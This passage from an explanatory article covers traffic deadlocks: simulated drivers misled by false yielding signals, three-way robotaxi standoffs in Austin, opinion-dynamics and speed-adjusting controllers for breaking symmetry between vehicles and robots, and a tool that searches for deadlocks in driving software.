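Most collisions occurred when A's lead was about 3.5 to 5.5 metres, or roughly a third to half a second. With a larger lead, A got through ahead of B by keeping its speed or accelerating slightly. With a smaller lead, A doubted the offer early enough to brake. In between, the lead was long enough to make the offer believable but too short for A to cross safely if the offer was false.

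In the simulated run, A had a lead of 4 metres. At 4.4 seconds it was about 21 metres from the middle of the crossing and could have stopped comfortably, but it chose to accelerate lightly because it expected B to slow down. B would have had to brake harder and harder to keep its promise, and A gradually stopped believing that it would. A braked at 5.8 seconds, which was too late because it was then at most 7 metres from the middle and only about 3 metres from the point where it would enter B's path. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs more than 6 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

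A broken rule can have the same effect as a false signal. In a follow-up, *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026), Schumann, Engström and colleagues put A on a priority road with a lead of 3.25 metres over B, which had a "give way" sign. They simulated the crossing 128 times, and B ignored the sign in half of the runs. A began to lose trust in B after about 3 seconds. In one run A braked at 5.0 seconds and avoided a crash, but in another it braked at 5.2 seconds and crashed.

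The follow-up also translates the agent's calculations into emotions. It treats an outcome worse than expected as a negative feeling, and uncertainty about whether there will be a collision as arousal. By this measure, A responded to B's violation with anger. The emotions don't affect A's driving in the model, but the researchers cite evidence that angry drivers take more risks and behave more selfishly. If so, real drivers might take longer than these agents to yield when both claim priority.

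There is some evidence from human drivers that trusting others to follow the rules delays a driver's reaction. In work on collision avoidance, Schumann and colleagues compared an earlier version of the model with people in a Canadian driving simulator. The people had a green light when another car turned into their lane without yielding. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs, although the researchers had set its parameters using other situations. When the researchers removed the model's expectation that other drivers obey the rules, it reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash, unlike the people.

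### What the model hasn't been tested on

Nobody has compared the crossing model with human drivers. The earlier version dealt only with a car that followed a fixed path and didn't react, so its success is little evidence of how the model would handle two drivers who respond to each other. Its tests also gave little support for epistemic value, which is the only reason agents in the crossing model send prompts. Removing epistemic value from the earlier version made almost no difference to how well it matched human collision avoidance, except when the driver's view was limited.

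Schumann and colleagues describe the signalling as a proof of concept, and they specified much of it by hand. An agent's belief about whether the other has offered to yield changes only when it sees or asks for a signal. The other car's movement has no effect on this belief, so an agent may ask a car that is far behind whether it intends to yield. The researchers would like movement to affect the belief, but they warn of a feedback loop. An agent confident that the other car would yield would predict that the other car would slow down, and might then treat its own prediction as further evidence of yielding.

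Signals are also unrealistically easy to see in the simulation. Distance and speed make no difference, and no driver misunderstands a signal by accident. Real drivers have to make out a gesture through a windscreen, and they may not know whether the other driver has seen theirs. Without these assumptions, there would probably be some deadlocks with signals alone.

The deadlock rates also depend on the agents' settings. Schumann and colleagues made the agents stricter about keeping their preferred speed because the search for a new plan sometimes failed to find that a stopped car could accelerate across a safe intersection. The collision-avoidance model was not sensitive to this setting in an earlier check, but that check didn't involve two cars stuck at a crossing. The agents also share the same settings, whereas human drivers differ in temperament. *A model of communication-enabled traffic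 interactions* (2023), an earlier simulation of two merging drivers, gives each driver separate thresholds for the risk they will accept, and changing these makes a driver more aggressive or more cautious. Such a difference might lead one of two cars that arrive together to go first, but the crossing experiment didn't test this.

Waymo has a commercial interest in this work. Three of the six researchers worked for Waymo, the company paid for part of the research at Delft, and two patent applications may cover some of the techniques. Waymo (2026) calls the collision-avoidance model ReD (Reference Driver) and uses it to judge how well its automated driver avoids crashes. The researchers suggest that the crossing model could also help to test automated vehicles in simulation. For such tests, it would matter greatly whether people at a real crossing stall, insist and give way as often as the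 simulated drivers do.

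## Standoffs between automated vehicles and between robots

The simulated drivers represent people, but driverless vehicles now also meet one another on the streets. In October 2026, Herger (2026) shared a video in *First Robotaxi Triell* of three driverless taxis facing off in front of amused pedestrians. The taxis were a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab. Herger argues that companies trained their vehicles to cope with erratic human drivers, but that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

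### What the videos show

A longer account, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), places the encounter on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. The video shows the Waymo and the Zoox meeting head-on, with the Cybercab caught up in it. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, and after several moves back and forth they were still stuck. This sounds closer to a livelock than to a standstill. On this account the Cybercab did try to yield, contrary to the headline's claim that none of the cars would.

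凤凰网 blames the software, saying that each company's program decides alone and that the vehicles have no equivalent of the glances and gestures human drivers use. That is a plausible guess, but the video can't confirm it, because it doesn't show what each program predicted or whether remote staff were guiding one of the cars. Neither account includes a statement from any of the three companies.

Meetings between automated vehicles will probably become more common as fleets grow. If the service area stays the same, doubling a fleet roughly quadruples how often two of its vehicles meet, because the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples. 凤凰网 reports that Waymo has about 250 vehicles in Austin, which form about 31,000 possible pairs. A fleet of 500 would form about 125,000.

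Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports a separate standoff from November. Chase Dowling, a passenger in the Cybercab, said that a Waymo had turned right at a light into the wrong lane while a second Waymo came up behind. Dowling's photographs show the Cybercab boxed in between the two. If this account is correct, the Cybercab clearly had priority, but it was blocked in front and behind, so one of the Waymos had to move first.

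A video of stationary cars may not show a dispute over priority. In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes two cars that seemed to have hit each other and a third that had stopped on meeting them. Waymo said in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* that two cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. The company's roadside staff drove the cars back to the depot manually, according to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*. The first two cars apparently stopped because they had touched rather than because each was waiting for the other.

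Qi and colleagues cite two news videos from 2024 as better examples of deadlock within one company's fleet, one at a narrow junction without signals and one in a parking lot. They reason that cars from the same company run identical strategies and so can't take different roles. But the proof about identical robots also requires exactly matching views of the scene, which two taxis in a parking lot would rarely have. A near tie, with some noise in what each car senses, is a likelier explanation than perfect symmetry.

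### Different policies and identical policies

Qi and colleagues use a small example to explain how coordination fails. Two robots stand midway between two charging bays, each with room for one robot. The robots succeed if they pick different bays, regardless of which robot takes which.

Robots built by different companies may have different ways of sharing out the bays. Each might be programmed to go left and leave the right-hand bay to the other. Either program would work with a robot that went right, but here both robots end up at the left-hand bay. Robots that run the same program and see the same scene also choose the same bay, for the reason given in the symmetry proof, even though the companies' preferences don't conflict.

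Companies with incompatible preferences could resolve standoffs by agreeing on a common rule. A common rule helps identical vehicles only if it refers to something that differs between them.

A designer may try to avoid both problems by programming one vehicle to lead and the other to follow. Those two vehicles can pass without trouble, but a company normally installs the same program across its fleet. If that program tells every vehicle to lead, two that meet will both claim priority. If it tells every vehicle to follow, both will wait. The company could number its vehicles and let the lower number go first, but then each vehicle has to obtain the other's number, and other companies' vehicles have to follow the same scheme.

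Qi and colleagues tested built-in strategies in a simulated corridor where two cars have to swap ends and there is one side pocket. Under plan A, one car pulls into the pocket, and under plan B the other does. A third strategy gives priority to whichever car is closer to the narrow part. The table shows how many of 100 runs succeeded for each pairing of strategies.

| Vehicle 1 follows | Vehicle 2: plan A | Vehicle 2: plan B | Vehicle 2: closer car first |
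|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 0 | 52 |
| Plan B | 0 | 100 | 65 |
| Closer car first | 48 | 51 | 76 |

When the plans differ, both cars drive forward or both pull aside, and no run succeeds. The distance rule does little better than a coin toss against a car with a fixed plan, because it doesn't depend on what that car is doing. Two cars both using the distance rule still fail in about a quarter of runs, mostly when they are almost equally close and noise or delay leads them to different conclusions. Their success rate is similar to the 74% that the model of misjudged arrivals gives when one car's true lead equals the typical error.

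### How a small difference grows into two roles

Qi and colleagues propose that a vehicle should keep both outcomes open and settle on one as it watches the other vehicle. Their method uses nonlinear opinion dynamics, a family of equations for how agents' leanings influence one another. Each agent holds a number, z, which its designers call an opinion. At a crossing, a positive z leans towards going and a negative z towards yielding. For two agents that need opposite roles, the equations are

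dz₁/dt = −d z₁ + ρ tanh(κ(z₁ − z₂))

dz₂/dt = −d z₂ + ρ tanh(κ(z₂ − z₁)).

The first term makes an opinion fade at the rate d if nothing sustains it. The second pushes each agent away from the other's opinion. The tanh function limits that push because its value always lies between −1 and 1. κ sets how sensitive the agent is to a difference in opinions, and ρ, the attention, sets how strongly it responds.

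Adding and subtracting the two equations shows what happens. In the sum the two tanh terms cancel, so z₁ + z₂ always fades at the rate d. A large positive sum is a mutual claim and a large negative one is a mutual deferral, so both die away. The difference, D = z₁ − z₂, follows

dD/dt = −dD + 2ρ tanh(κD).

For small D, tanh(κD) is nearly κD, and the right-hand side becomes (2ρκ − d)D. The difference therefore grows if

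ρ > d/(2κ),

and shrinks if ρ is smaller. Below this critical level of attention, two undecided agents stay undecided. Above it, the undecided state is unstable, like a ball on top of a hill, and any small difference pushes the agents towards opposite roles.

In the charging-bay example, d, κ and ρ are all 3, so the critical level is 0.5. The table compares that setting with two values of ρ near the threshold.

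| Attention, ρ | A small difference in opinions | Where the opinions settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | halves every 1.16 units of time | both at 0 |
| 0.6 | doubles every 1.16 units of time | about 0.13 and −0.13 |
| 3 | doubles every 0.05 units of time | about 1 and −1 |

Suppose both agents start by claiming priority, with opinions of almost exactly 1 that differ by 0.001. With ρ = 3, after 0.6 units of time one opinion is about 0.67 and the other about −0.33. One agent then leans towards going and the other towards yielding, although neither had a better claim at the start.

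The method also works when one agent's opinion is fixed. If the second agent's opinion stays at 1, the first agent's falls to about −1, even if it also began at 1. An exact tie is the exception, because if D is zero and nothing disturbs it, D stays at zero, as the symmetry proof requires.

Cars from different companies can't read each other's opinions, so each has to estimate the other's opinion from its movement. In the corridor, a car compares the other car's velocity with the velocity each possible manoeuvre would produce. The estimate is positive if the other car's motion matches "drive forward" better than "pull aside".

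### What the guarantee covers

Qi and colleagues proved that an agent using their method reaches an acceptable outcome with any rational partner, whether or not the partner reacts to it and whether or not it runs the same program. "Rational" here means only that the partner always takes an action that could be part of some acceptable outcome. A car that always drives forward counts as rational, because that works if the other car pulls aside. The proof relies on several further conditions:

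- Only two agents meet, and each role comes down to a choice between two options.
- Both agents know which pairs of actions are acceptable and which roles go together.
- Attention is above the critical level.
- The opinions settle before either agent has to act.
- Each agent's estimate of the other's opinion is accurate enough to lead to matching roles.

Near a tie, Lamport's argument implies that the opinions may not settle in time. The guarantee assumes that this doesn't happen.

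In the first of three simulated case studies, a car joins a road from a slip lane. Another car on the road may hold its speed or slow down, and the joining car has to decide whether to merge ahead of it or behind it. An estimate of the other car's intention is enough for this, and the joining car doesn't need to know its exact speed. Suppose that both cars are 100 metres from the merge point, can drive at any steady speed between 10 and 20 metres per second, and need a gap of 10 metres. They merge safely if one drives at least 10% faster than the other. No single speed is safe against every speed the other car might choose. But if the joining car knows that the other is driving below 15 metres per second, any speed from 16.5 upwards is safe. If it knows that the other is driving at 15 or above, any speed up to about 13.6 is safe.

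The joining car merged safely in all 100 trials against cars that held a random fixed speed, and in all 100 trials against cars that used the same method but started with a random preference for going or yielding. It also merged safely in one run where the other car kept switching between high and low speeds.

In the second study, two robot arms on opposite sides of a table sort coloured cubes into baskets. The arms have to reach into different halves of the table, and when they carry cubes across, one has to pass above the other. Each arm holds two opinions, one for left or right and one for above or below, and uses whichever matters at that stage of the task. The arms finished the task in all 20 trials. With the link between their opinions switched off, they finished in 3 of 20. With one arm as permanent leader, they finished in 11. A fixed leader breaks the symmetry, but when something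 delayed the leader, the follower kept waiting for an arm that couldn't move.

The third study uses the corridor again. Before the cars meet, a program finds every pair of manoeuvres that forms a Nash equilibrium on a grid of nine squares, and the opinions then determine the choice between them. The method succeeded in all 100 runs against each of plan A, plan B, the distance rule and itself. In a larger simulation, ten cars drove through a district of narrow streets without a collision or deadlock, though no car had to deal with more than one other at a time.

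These results are strong for a simulation, although 100 successes out of 100 can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%. The corridor study also assumes that each car has data on where the other is heading, which may not be true of taxis from different companies. Every partner in the tests had a plan that could work if the other agent responded the right way, and none behaved like the Waymo that reportedly turned into the wrong lane.

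The method's flexibility could also become a weakness, because an opinion-guided car yields to any car that visibly refuses to. A company could therefore save its passengers time by programming its cars never to give way. If two companies did this, their cars would fail against each other every time, as plans A and B do. The method guarantees that a cooperative car can avoid deadlock with a stubborn one, but it doesn't give companies a reason to make their cars cooperative.

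### Groups of robots that adjust their speed

Qi and colleagues point out that their equations no longer ensure that everyone settles on a suitable role when there are more than two agents. Sinhmar and colleagues published a controller in October 2026 that handles groups of any size. It uses related equations but does not use estimates of other robots' opinions. Each robot follows its planned path and changes only its speed, and the other robots respond to that change.

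A robot's decision state z, positive for speeding up and negative for slowing down, follows

τ dz/dt = −ρz + tanh(uh).

Here τ sets how slowly z responds, and ρ is now the rate at which z fades. The attention u rises as z moves away from zero in either direction, so a robot that has begun to decide reacts more strongly to later evidence. The evidence h is the sum of one contribution from each robot on a conflicting course. Each contribution is positive when this robot is due to arrive first and negative when the other is, and its magnitude is greater when the two would pass closer together.

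A robot also divides its attention among its conflicts, giving more weight to serious ones and to those in which it is due to arrive later. Two robots due to arrive together may treat the same conflict differently if one of them has several other robots to avoid. This creates asymmetries in a crowd that are absent when two robots meet alone on a bridge.

The earlier two robots start adjusting their speeds, the smaller the change they need, because the second must not enter the contested stretch until the first has left it. If both robots start adjusting their speeds 40 metres from a stretch 4 metres long, the second has to travel about 9% slower than the first. If they start 10 metres away, it has to travel about 29% slower. Longer-range sensors therefore allow gentler changes of speed, and robots that notice each other late may have to stop.

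The length of the contested stretch depends on the angle α at which the paths cross. If the robots must keep a distance s apart, the stretch extends s/sin α on either side of the crossing point. With s = 2 metres, it extends 2 metres at a right angle, 4 metres at 30 degrees and 11.5 metres at 10 degrees. As the paths approach a head-on course, the stretch grows without limit. Changing speed can't get two robots past each other in a single lane, so Sinhmar and colleagues exclude head-on encounters from their guarantee and leave them to a separate program that plans new paths.

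Researchers tested the new controller in 50 random simulations for each of five group sizes, from 4 to 32 robots. In all 250 simulations, every robot reached its goal, stayed on its path and kept a safe distance from the others. Methods designed mainly to avoid collisions did worse, and LivePoint, the best of the rival methods, became less reliable as the groups grew. Every robot in a simulation used the same method, so the tests don't show how the new controller would perform among robots using other methods.

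They also tried the controller on six small wheeled robots that crossed a room at about 0.2 metres per second. In two trials, the robots started on opposite sides of a circle and headed across it. No robot had a built-in rank, and a difference of no more than 2.5 centimetres in starting positions between the trials was enough to change the order. One robot went through first in one trial and last in the other. However, cameras in the room tracked all the robots, so they didn't have to find each other with their own sensors.

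The guarantee holds only if every robot cooperates and runs the same controller, so it doesn't cover the Austin standoff, which involved three companies and a head-on meeting. Qi and colleagues' guarantee allows for different programs and head-on meetings, but only between two vehicles.

### Right-hand rules, auctions and small disturbances

Simpler methods can run on simpler software but often depend more on how the other vehicle behaves. A rule that gives priority to traffic from the right works only if both vehicles follow it, and it doesn't settle a head-on meeting in a corridor, where neither vehicle is on the other's right. Priority by arrival order works from any direction, as long as both vehicles agree on which arrived first.

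An auction can take account of how much each passenger wants to go first. Suppose one passenger would pay 30 cents to avoid a 3-second delay and another would pay 10. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the loser's bid, so the first car goes ahead and its passenger pays 10 cents. Neither passenger can gain by bidding more or less than going first is worth to them. But Sinhmar and colleagues note that auctions at junctions rely on a manager and on radio links between the vehicles and the roadside. The manager also has to break ties, perhaps by tossing a coin, because two identical taxis with equally patient passengers would make the same bid.

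Other designers add a small disturbance, such as random acceleration or a probing movement, when robots get stuck or just before. Rohan Chandra and colleagues use the term "social mini-games" for encounters at doorways, hallways and intersections where robots have conflicting goals and can't communicate. Their robots slightly change their motion in advance to reach a state from which they won't deadlock. Qi and colleagues object that disturbances of this general kind don't guarantee a way out and may break safety limits. The two robots' changes also have to differ, as random retries do. Opinion dynamics also relies on small differences, but feedback enlarges them, so designers don't have to choose a disturbance of the right size.

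| Method | What it needs from the other vehicle | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in role | the opposite role | two vehicles with the same role |
| Priority from the right | the same rule | head-on meetings and circular conflicts |
| Arrival order | the same judgment of who was first | near ties |
| Auction | a bid, and a link to the same manager | junctions without a manager |
| Small disturbance | a different movement, or none | both vehicles make the same move |
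| Opinion dynamics, as Qi and colleagues use it | readable movement and a plan that some reply would suit | three or more vehicles, or misread movements |
| The speed controller of Sinhmar and colleagues | the same controller | head-on meetings and uncooperative vehicles |

### Searching for deadlocks before they reach the road

Developers usually test a driving program in one simulated car surrounded by scripted traffic. Such tests can miss deadlocks that occur only when two cars are running the program. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that puts the same program in several cars and searches for situations in which they block one another. In the paper's example, one car is going straight through a junction and another is turning left across its path. Each stops to let the other go, and both remain stopped.

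Which car a neural-network driving program is waiting for can't be read directly from the program, so the tool infers it from movement. It counts a car as stopped if its speed stays below a small limit, such as 0.01 metres per second, for a minimum time. It then predicts the path the car would have taken and checks whether another car's predicted path overlaps with it in both place and time. If so, it draws an arrow from the stopped car to the other one. Two cars waiting for each other form a loop of two arrows, and three cars can form a longer loop. The tool counts any loop as a deadlock, which matches the circular wait in Coffman's conditions, whether the cars are all claiming priority or all yielding.

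Testing random traffic scenes is an inefficient way to find deadlocks because they are rare. Even five cars, each with ten possible combinations of route and departure time, produce 100,000 possible scenes. The tool starts with a few scenes and changes the cars' routes so that their paths cross, or their departure times so that they reach the same place at the same time. If a changed scene produces a stronger conflict than the original, the tool keeps it as a starting point for further changes.

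Cheng and colleagues tested two driving programs in CARLA, a widely used simulator. Roach uses a trained neural network to choose its actions, while OpenCDA has separate modules for tasks such as planning and lets cars exchange messages. The researchers' tool found an average of 188.2 deadlock scenes. They compared it with random search and an existing tool for testing several automated cars together, and the better of these found an average of 58.8.

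These counts measure how well the tool searches, and a longer search would presumably find more. They don't measure how often the programs would get stuck in ordinary traffic, because the tool deliberately brings the cars into conflict. A scene also counts as soon as a loop appears, even if one of the cars would have moved off a few seconds later. Since every automated car in a scene runs the same program, the tool can find standoffs within one company's fleet but not between companies. To look for a standoff like the one in Austin, a tester would have to run the software of Waymo, Zoox and Tesla in a single simulation.
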